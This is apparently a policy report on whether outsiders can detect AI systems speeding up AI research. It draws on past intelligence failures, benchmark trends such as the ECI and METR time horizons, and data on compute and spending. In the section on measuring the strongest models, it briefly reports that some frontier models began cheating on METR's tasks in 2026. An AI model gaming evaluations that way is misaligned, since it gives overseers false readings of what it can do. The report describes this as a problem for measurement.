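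In *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, Abraham Ben-Zvi (1995) disputes the usual emphasis on the assumption about Egypt. Dayan had largely abandoned it by late September, at least for the Syrian front, and was beginning to expect an attack there. He and the generals underestimated how well the Arab armies would fight, so they believed that modest reinforcements would be enough. Elazar's conduct fits this account. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how he put the regular army on high alert on 5 October despite the reassuring estimate, but this was far from sufficient. The Egyptians could not understand why Israel was doing so little. According to the Mossad's source, in a report from the Israel State Archives, one explanation they considered was that Israel was watching and ready to destroy their army.

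### Whether such failures can be prevented

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reform will end intelligence failures. He gave three reasons: the evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about what it means, and the reforms that follow each failure weaken over time. An official assigned to argue against the majority view, for example, soon becomes part of the routine, and colleagues stop listening. The remedies also work against each other. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms, and after enough false alarms people respond less to the next one. Preparing for the worst every time would remove the need to judge each warning, but few states can afford it, and an anxious neighbour might see the preparations as a threat.

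Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, puts most of the blame for major failures on leaders. He gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but thought he could prevent it by avoiding any defensive step that might look provocative. The economist Thomas Schelling saw a more ordinary problem. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he wrote that people tend to hold back until they feel certain the crisis has come, and by then they have usually missed the chance to act.

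Betts built his argument mostly on failures. Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compared failures with successes to find out what made the difference. Ambiguous evidence and sceptical officials preceded both. Dahl found that attacks were prevented when intelligence services obtained precise, tactical information, such as a date and a target, and leaders were willing to act on it. More imagination and better analysis mattered less. Kimmel knew from the warnings of November 1941 that war was near, but they gave him nothing specific to do, whereas his successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, knew where to send his carriers before Midway.

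The two positions can be reconciled, because Dahl's condition is that leaders be receptive, and Betts expects that they won't be. The case of Israel also shows that precise warnings tend to arrive late. Marwan's report was about as specific as a warning can be, and Meir acted on it, but Marwan could not have reported a firm date before Sadat had fixed one. Earlier evidence is vaguer, and leaders have to be willing to take modest steps in response to it.

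The argument revived after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. *Strategic Surprise*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, rejects the view that surprise is almost inevitable and looks for ways intelligence services can prepare better. A 2025 essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, assumes that nobody can fully avoid surprise. It recommends that agencies also prepare "contingency intelligence", meaning ways to cope with the aftermath of an event they did not foresee. Governments could do both, and probably should for self-acceleration, since Betts's reasons apply to it at least as strongly as to war.

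### The atomic bomb, seen from a library and from the air

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, worked out from foreign journals in a library that the Americans were trying to build an atomic bomb. Two years earlier, he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. Now an air force lieutenant, he used some free time in Voronezh to look for reactions to his discovery, and found none. Papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and the leading physicists in the field were no longer publishing on anything else either. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence was proof of secret work abroad, and urged him to start a Soviet project.

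Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he knew how much physicists normally published. They had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone, so the silence was striking. He was also right about the cause, since American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers that might help Germany. But the war had also drawn many physicists into work on radar, which could explain at least part of the silence. He also couldn't tell from missing papers how far the Americans had got. Soviet spies in Britain had been sending detailed reports on bomb research since the autumn of 1941, and those reports probably did more than Flyorov's letter to persuade Moscow. AI companies now publish less than they once did, but commercial rivalry alone could explain that.

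After the war, the United States had to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American analysts had based their estimates largely on uranium supply. They thought uranium was scarce in the Soviet Union and underestimated how much ore it was getting from Central Asia and Eastern Europe. They also did not know how much of the American design Soviet spies had obtained.

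The United States detected the Soviet test within days because some officials had not trusted the forecasts. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed since 1947 for a system to detect foreign nuclear explosions, when most experts thought a Soviet test was years off. By 1949, air force planes were flying regular routes with filter papers that trapped dust from the air. On 3 September, a filter paper from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, well above the alert threshold of 50. Chemists found fresh fission products in dust from further flights and dated the explosion to the end of August. A panel of senior scientists accepted the evidence on 19 September. A CIA paper dated the next day still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

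This was the system's 112th alert. The air force had traced all the others to natural causes, so judging by that record alone, the new one had less than a 1% chance of being real. Yet those 111 false alarms did the system far less harm than a single false alarm did in Israel in 1973, because an alert led only to another flight and some laboratory work. Nobody had to call up an army or stake a reputation on it, so the operators could set the threshold low and use later tests to identify the false alarms.

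The filters could show that the Soviet programme had succeeded only after the fact, and they showed nothing about its progress in the preceding four years. Public benchmarks have some of the same weakness as evidence of AI progress, because most of them measure a finished model.

### An anthrax outbreak and a defector

Beginning in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. US officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. When the United States raised the matter in 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten contaminated meat.

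Both explanations could account for an anthrax outbreak, but they predicted different details. Contaminated meat would mainly cause gut disease in people who had bought it from the same suppliers, while airborne spores would cause lung disease in people who had been downwind on the same day. Outsiders could not get the medical records or the addresses of the dead, so the dispute lasted for more than a decade, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed families in the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, which matched the wind direction on 2 April.

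The outbreak exposed at most one laboratory in a far larger programme. From the early 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, employed thousands of people across the Soviet Union to develop weapons from plague, smallpox and other diseases. Outsiders could learn little from its buildings and purchases, because a vaccine plant also needs fermenters and secure laboratories. Western governments grasped the scale only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. When American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, including chambers for testing aerosols.

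A software laboratory has the same dual character. An observer who sees a company run many small experiments cannot tell from that whether people or AI systems designed them. In the Soviet case, outsiders learned more from one senior insider than from ten years of argument over indirect evidence, but nobody of that rank defected until the programme had been running for more than fifteen years.

### The false alarm over Iraq

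In an October 2002 national estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the US-led invasion of March 2003, a search team of more than a thousand people found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

This error was partly a reaction to an earlier one. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than the agencies had believed, and the agencies did not want to underestimate it again. The inspectors left in 1998, so there was little new evidence after that. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from a single defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom the CIA had not been able to question. Aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy were taken as evidence of a uranium programme, although specialists at the US Department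 of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had obstructed inspectors for years and liked his enemies, above all Iran, to be unsure what weapons he had. When searches found nothing, many analysts put it down to good concealment, so no search result could have shown them that they were wrong.

UN inspectors quickly corrected the earlier assessments once they had access to Iraq. They returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months without finding any stockpile. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion began, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his staff had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

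It is unclear how much the estimate mattered. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, discusses claims that Democrats in Congress, not the administration, asked for it, that only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at it before they voted on the war, and that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser read it in full. If so, the public campaign for war would probably have gone ahead without it. Officials could likewise cite an alarm about AI when it supports a policy they already favour and otherwise ignore it.

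### Four kinds of failure

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* summarises the work of Thomas Mahnken, who describes warning as a chain of four parts. It starts with an enemy action that intelligence services may or may not observe, and analysts must then make sense of whatever the services collect. The chain can break at any point, and in most of these cases it broke at more than one.

| Kind of failure | In surprise attacks | In secret programmes | What might have helped |
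|---|---|---|---|
| Signal absent | Couriers carried Japan's orders for Pearl Harbor by hand | The CIA could not see how close the Soviet bomb was in 1949 | New sources, years in advance |
| Signal misread | Israeli analysts took Egypt's build-up for an exercise | US analysts took Iraq's secrecy as proof of weapons | A serious rival explanation, and a way to test it |
| Signal not passed on | Kimmel never learned of Japan's five-area plan of Pearl Harbor | Biopreparat's senior staff knew its purpose, and foreign governments did not | A route from the people who know to the people who need to |
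| Signal not acted on | Short guarded only against sabotage | Governments went to war in 2003 despite the inspectors' findings | A response agreed before the evidence is certain |

Company data about AI research most resemble a signal that nobody has passed on. Staff use the data every day to decide which experiments to run. Governments lack them because the people who hold them fear that sharing them would give away something valuable, which is much the same reason that Kimmel lacked the diplomatic intercepts. Outsiders will therefore probably gain more from access to the data than from cleverer readings of public signs. People with access settled the argument over Sverdlovsk within about two years, after it had gone on for 13 years on the basis of public signs.

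Access to company data would not prevent the other kinds of failure. Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the data that METR saw, so outsiders could easily misread it too. A government office that collects company data without hiring people who can interpret it could leave it unused, like the 26,581 messages from 1941 that went unread. Some of the evidence may also not exist, because a company may never have measured how much of its progress comes from AI.

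AI companies differ from hostile states in several ways, most of which make them easier to observe. A government can legally require companies on its territory to keep records and answer questions, which no one could require of the Soviet Union. Researchers at AI companies change employers, talk to friends at rival laboratories and sometimes speak to journalists, whereas Pasechnik had to flee his country. Companies also want customers and investors to know how good their models are, so they reveal a great deal that a weapons programme would hide. The same motive can lead them to exaggerate, somewhat as Saddam Hussein let others believe he had weapons that he did not have.

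Outsiders are worse off than the intelligence services were in two respects. First, a nuclear explosion releases material in proportions not found in nature, which the wind spreads even if the explosion is secret, while a better training method leaves no such trace. Second, a democratic government is less free to spy on its own companies than on an enemy. It cannot lawfully tap their networks or plant agents among their staff just to learn about their research, so unless it passes a law or reaches an agreement with them, it may have to rely on what they choose to tell it.

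The older comparison with secret weapons programmes fits better across borders. An American disclosure law does not apply to a laboratory in Hangzhou, and most governments have little power over the internal research of companies in California. For them, the methods of 1949 and 1979 are still relevant: watching for signs that cannot be hidden, keeping more than one explanation open, and being ready to listen to insiders who come forward.

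## What public tests of AI models can show about the pace of progress

Anyone can follow the scores that released AI models get on standard tests, and two organisations turn those scores into long-run trends. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and METR does it by estimating how long a task a model can complete. Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024, and the newest ECI scores may show another speed-up.

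### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Tracking progress for longer requires linking old tests to new ones, as Epoch AI does with 41 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners may need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*:

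expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
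| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI distinguishes well between models near 145, but it is of little use for comparing a model at 170 with one at 175, since both should score above 99% on the test.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models that have taken both old and new tests to link the two. If one model scores 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the new test is probably harder. These links allow a later model that takes only new tests to be placed on the same scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI makes no assumptions about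 release dates or training compute in the calculation, so the method does not force the scores to follow a smooth trend.

Because the unit depends on the statistical model, ten points at one end of the scale may not represent the same gain as ten points at the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same as the step from 85 to 100. If ECI scores began rising twice as fast, research might have sped up by more or less than a factor of two.

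### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which generally falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks that take an expert ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and 10% of those that take 24 hours. Its horizon is two hours, even if it finishes a two-hour task in five minutes. METR plots horizons against release dates and measures the pace of progress by how long the best horizon takes to double.

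METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain. METR averages the successful attempts, but some tasks had few attempts, and where nobody succeeded it used a rough estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how this uncertainty affects the final figures. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For example, an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon, so the rate of growth stays the same.

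An error that grew with task length would matter more. If METR's fastest people worked on its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would be quicker than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily for longer tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress can also seem to speed up or slow down, then, simply because models have reached an easier or harder stretch of tasks.

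### The speed-up of 2024 and the scores of late 2026

Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. METR's time horizons showed a similar speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that scores had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The exact date of the speed-up is hard to determine because the best score barely moved between March 2023 and April 2024, from 126.2 to 127.6, and then reached 136.6 by mid-September.

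Epoch AI compared four measures of capability to check whether the bend appeared on only one scale, and several showed a clear acceleration. Most of the evidence came from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The acceleration was also detected in hindsight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the index and proposes using it to detect acceleration caused by AI, but it came out 20 months after April 2024.

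In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record, with 169. A week later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

These scores are above the earlier trend. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and a straight line fitted to their scores rises by 14.2 points a year. The line reaches about 168 on 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and the model scored 6 points more than that. It also scored 11.5 points more than Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June. That gain is equivalent to about 27 points a year, nearly double the earlier pace. But this rate is based on two models, and Epoch AI recalculates the scale as new results arrive, so scores published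 in different months may not be exactly comparable.

### How long a doubling of pace takes to show

Suppose the trend really does steepen from 14 to 28 points a year, and that individual models typically miss the trend line by 3 points. The standard error of the new slope, which measures its uncertainty, depends on this scatter and on how widely the models are spread in time:

standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances from the middle date)

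Six models spread evenly over six months lie 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 years on either side of the middle date. The squares of these six distances add up to 0.175, and the square root of that is 0.42. Dividing the typical scatter of scores around the trend line, 3 points, by 0.42 gives a standard error for the slope of about 7 points a year. The slope has changed by 14 points a year, which is barely two standard errors. With twelve models spread over a year, the standard error would be about 2.8 points a year, and the same change would be five standard errors.

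| Time since the change | Models released | Standard error, points a year | Size of the change in standard errors | Chance that the measured change exceeds two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 17 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 6 months | 6 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 48% |
| 9 months | 9 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 92% |
| 12 months | 12 | 2.8 | 5.1 | over 99% |

An observer who waited for a change of two standard errors before raising the alarm would therefore detect the doubling within six months only about half the time. If nothing had changed, a single test would give a false alarm about 2% of the time. Repeating the test every month would raise the chance of at least one false alarm.

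The calculation assumes that observers know the old slope, know when the change happened, and can treat the models' errors as independent. Not knowing the old slope exactly makes little difference, because 13 models determine it to within about 1.6 points a year even if they scatter by 3 points. Not knowing the date matters more, because an observer who tries several starting dates and keeps the most striking result is more likely to mistake random scatter for a change in slope. The errors are probably not independent either, since models from one company share training methods and the models are scored on many of the same tests. If the six models came in three pairs, each with a shared error, the standard error would rise to nearly 10 and the change would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

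The estimate of 3 points of scatter may be too high. The 13 record-setting models lie only about 1.2 points from their trend line, and with that little scatter, three months would be enough to reach two standard errors. However, record holders are a selected group, and Epoch AI's 90% intervals for single recent models extend about 3 points either way, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 2 points.

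Observers could tell sooner whether the pace has changed by measuring how far new models score above the earlier trend line. Six months after the pace doubled, a typical new model would score 7 points above that line, more than twice the assumed scatter. But a single better method found by people could raise scores by the same amount, after which progress would return to its old pace. Fable 5.2's extra 6 points could reflect either a faster pace or a one-time gain.

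The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, ran into the same difficulty with time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a still faster trend.

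The release lag adds to every delay in the table. For example, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September but published its findings on 9 November, when Anthropic announced the model. The model was at least a month and a half old by then. With a constant lag of three months, the twelve-month delay would become fifteen months.

A growing lag between development and release would also make public progress look slower. Suppose a company's internal models gain 28 points a year while its release lag lengthens from two months to five over that year. The models it releases in those twelve months then reflect only nine months of development, so outsiders see a rise of 21 points. The pace appears to have increased by 7 points a year instead of 14, and even after a year that increase is only about 2.5 standard errors.

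If governments waited a year to be nearly certain, AI would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in two years, plus any gains companies had not yet released.

### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

METR's November 2026 review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The review continues METR's time horizon chart with a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes these tasks as more open-ended than the old ones and, by METR's estimates, far longer for people to complete. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI, working from METR's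 later results, put the doubling time since late 2024 at about four months. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR needed longer tasks because the best models could complete nearly all of the previous set. Of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) adopted in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval spans more than 14 months of progress. When a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on its few failures, so one more or one fewer can change the result a great deal.

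Longer tasks help, but testers have to find out how long they take people. Timing an expert on a week-long task takes a week of the expert's time, so testers increasingly rely on estimates. AISI timed people on just over a third of its cybersecurity tasks. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Some models also get good results by cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the strongest models began doing this on METR's tasks during 2026, while also becoming too capable for those tasks to measure well.

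Scores also depend on test-time compute, the computing power that a model uses while it works on a task. When AISI estimates time horizons, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without this limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. In its simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that more would probably have improved the results. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so scores under a fixed limit understate their progress. If the limit rose over time, however, it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from better models and how much from the extra tokens.

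The ECI has a similar weakness, because a company can shift the public record by deciding to sell a more expensive version of a model. Five of the 13 record holders were OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computing power for each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, while the ordinary GPT-5.5, released the same day, scored 158.7. The difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the old pace.

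Test results can depend heavily on the software that testers put around a model, which lets it use tools or split a job into steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best outside software had raised average success rates on SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, by almost 40% in late 2024. A company that uses its own model with better tools and more computing power may get much better results than any outside tester does.

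Public trends also leave out models that companies do not release, and METR skips some releases because it lacks the staff to test them all. Models can also improve between releases. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that someone looking only at public models can argue that there was a single jump in 2026 and no lasting change of pace. That argument is harder to make with Anthropic's internal version of the index, which METR has examined, though analysts dispute the trend it shows.

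### Tasks with clear answers and real research

Most public tests use tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train models on similar tasks with reinforcement learning. Choosing a research direction is harder to mark, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

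Hong tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real work from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR similarly judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on public tests with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the test-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the test-based horizons from ECI scores, and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's.

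If the ratio stayed constant, public tests would exaggerate what models can do but could still reveal a change of pace. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the public trend predicted. If so, public tests would also exaggerate the speed of progress. Four months of data from one company is too little to be confident of this, just as six ECI scores are barely enough to detect a doubling.

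The gap may matter less in AI research than in other work, because much AI research consists of improving a number. METR based its judgment of Mythos 5.2 partly on a task of this kind, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Models could become very good at such work while people still decided what to research, and research could speed up considerably before AI did well on any test of judgment.

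## Outside signs in computing, money, staff and published results

Benchmarks measure models after companies release them. Outsiders can also watch what goes into AI research, mainly chips, money and people, and some of what comes out, such as papers, proofs and warnings from staff. Some of these signs appear before a release. Most of them also appear when a company is simply growing, and the leading AI companies are growing very fast.

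### Chips, data centres and power

A company whose AI systems did more of its research would want more chips, both to run those systems and to test their ideas. Outsiders can count chips fairly well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) takes OpenAI's own figures for the electrical capacity of its rented data centres and converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

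| End of year | OpenAI's capacity, gigawatts | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million | 1.1 |

Capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled each year, while computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. Spending can be used to check these figures. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew steadily that year, the stock averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and the bill comes to about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, a plausible rental price.

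Estimates for other companies are rougher. Google owns more AI chips than anyone else, but outsiders cannot see how many its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets to use. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at the end of 2025 at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It also did not publish its estimates for the end of 2025 until May 2026.

A surge in chip buying is only slightly more likely with self-acceleration than without it, because rapid growth is normal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Customers account for much of the demand. Jaime Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it. Some of the spending pays for future capacity, such as data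 centre leases and power contracts, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out.

A company can also gain a lot of compute without any construction. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its rival xAI, and satellite pictures of the building would have shown no change. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic probably had a little over a million at the end of 2025, so this one contract may have increased its compute by more than a quarter.

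### Most Claude models fell below 10²⁶ operations

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Caputo (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025) pointed out that such rules assume stronger AI comes from larger training runs, and that companies were already turning to other methods.

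On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. Four days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

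In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. "Most" still allows exceptions. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov lowered his earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for some of Anthropic's mid-sized Opus models, but thought that the larger Fable and Mythos models might well exceed 10²⁶.

Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that Epoch AI's estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that half the models have no estimate. No company has published a training compute figure for any of the models that led the field.

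A warning system built on training compute has two problems. The first is that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The table shows how soon a company could train an equally able model without crossing a legal threshold.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Months until 10²⁶ operations are enough | Months until 10²⁵ are enough | Time gained from the lower threshold |
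|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 | 37 | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 6 | 18 | 12 months |
| 30-fold | 4 | 12 | 8 months |

A fixed threshold thus stops working soonest when progress is fastest, which is when governments would most need it.

The second problem is that outsiders can mistake a sharp acceleration in software for ordinary growth in hardware. They can estimate how much methods have improved by dividing the growth in effective compute by the growth in training compute. Suppose benchmark scores imply that effective compute rose twelvefold in a year. Observers who assume that training compute grew fourfold, as it usually has, will conclude that methods improved threefold, which is also normal. But if the company used no more training compute than the year before, methods improved twelvefold. Estimates of training compute that were always ten times too high would still show the right growth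 rate, so the danger comes from errors that grow each year.

Low training compute doesn't show that AI made the improvements. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish also thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs grow little. But people may have found most of the better algorithms so far. A small model may also have learned from a larger model's output, in which case its own training compute could leave out much of the computing used to create it.

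Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. Earlier work by Epoch AI, by contrast, pointed out that a fixed threshold covers more and more models as training runs grow, so regulators must either handle the additional models or raise the threshold. Sacks objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers. A low threshold can still help governments decide which companies to question, provided they do not also use it to judge how fast research is moving.

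### What compute data can still show

Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can run experiments only on the chips it has, so its total stock limits how much of a speed-up extra hardware could explain. If total compute stayed flat for a year while models improved twice as fast, observers could largely rule out hardware as the cause. This test rarely helps now because every leading company keeps adding chips, but it would help during a chip shortage or under an international agreement to limit chips.

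Outsiders can learn very little about individual training runs from a company's total compute. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months, or 2% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. A company could train a record-breaking model without any visible change in its power use or its accounts.

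This also worries people who want to verify international agreements by monitoring large data centres. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms, on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored clusters will soon be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and roughly guesses that a model as strong as Claude Fable 5 would take 10²⁶ operations even with the better methods of 2026.

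Observers can also use chip counts to estimate the maximum number of AI researchers a company could run at once, but they need to adjust the counts. Jason Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An estimate based on raw computing power would have missed more than half of the increase in potential AI labour.

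### How a company divides its compute

The share of compute that goes to research would be more informative than the total. A company that expected its AI systems to improve each other quickly might move chips from serving customers to that research. Customers would notice stricter usage limits or higher prices within days, but growing demand for the product would have the same effects.

Outsiders can estimate research's share of compute spending only by subtraction. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a quarter on compute and earns $12 billion from customers, and analysts think serving those customers takes 40–60% of revenue. Serving them would then take $4.8–7.2 billion, leaving $2.8–5.2 billion for everything else. Research could be 30% of compute spending or 50%, and the company could move from one to the other without contradicting any public figure.

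Use of AI agents inside the company is even harder to see, because it can start small and grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If such agents used 0.1% of a company's chips in January and their use doubled monthly, they would use 1.6% in May and 13% in August. An outsider who could see only the company's total chip use might not notice the growth until summer.

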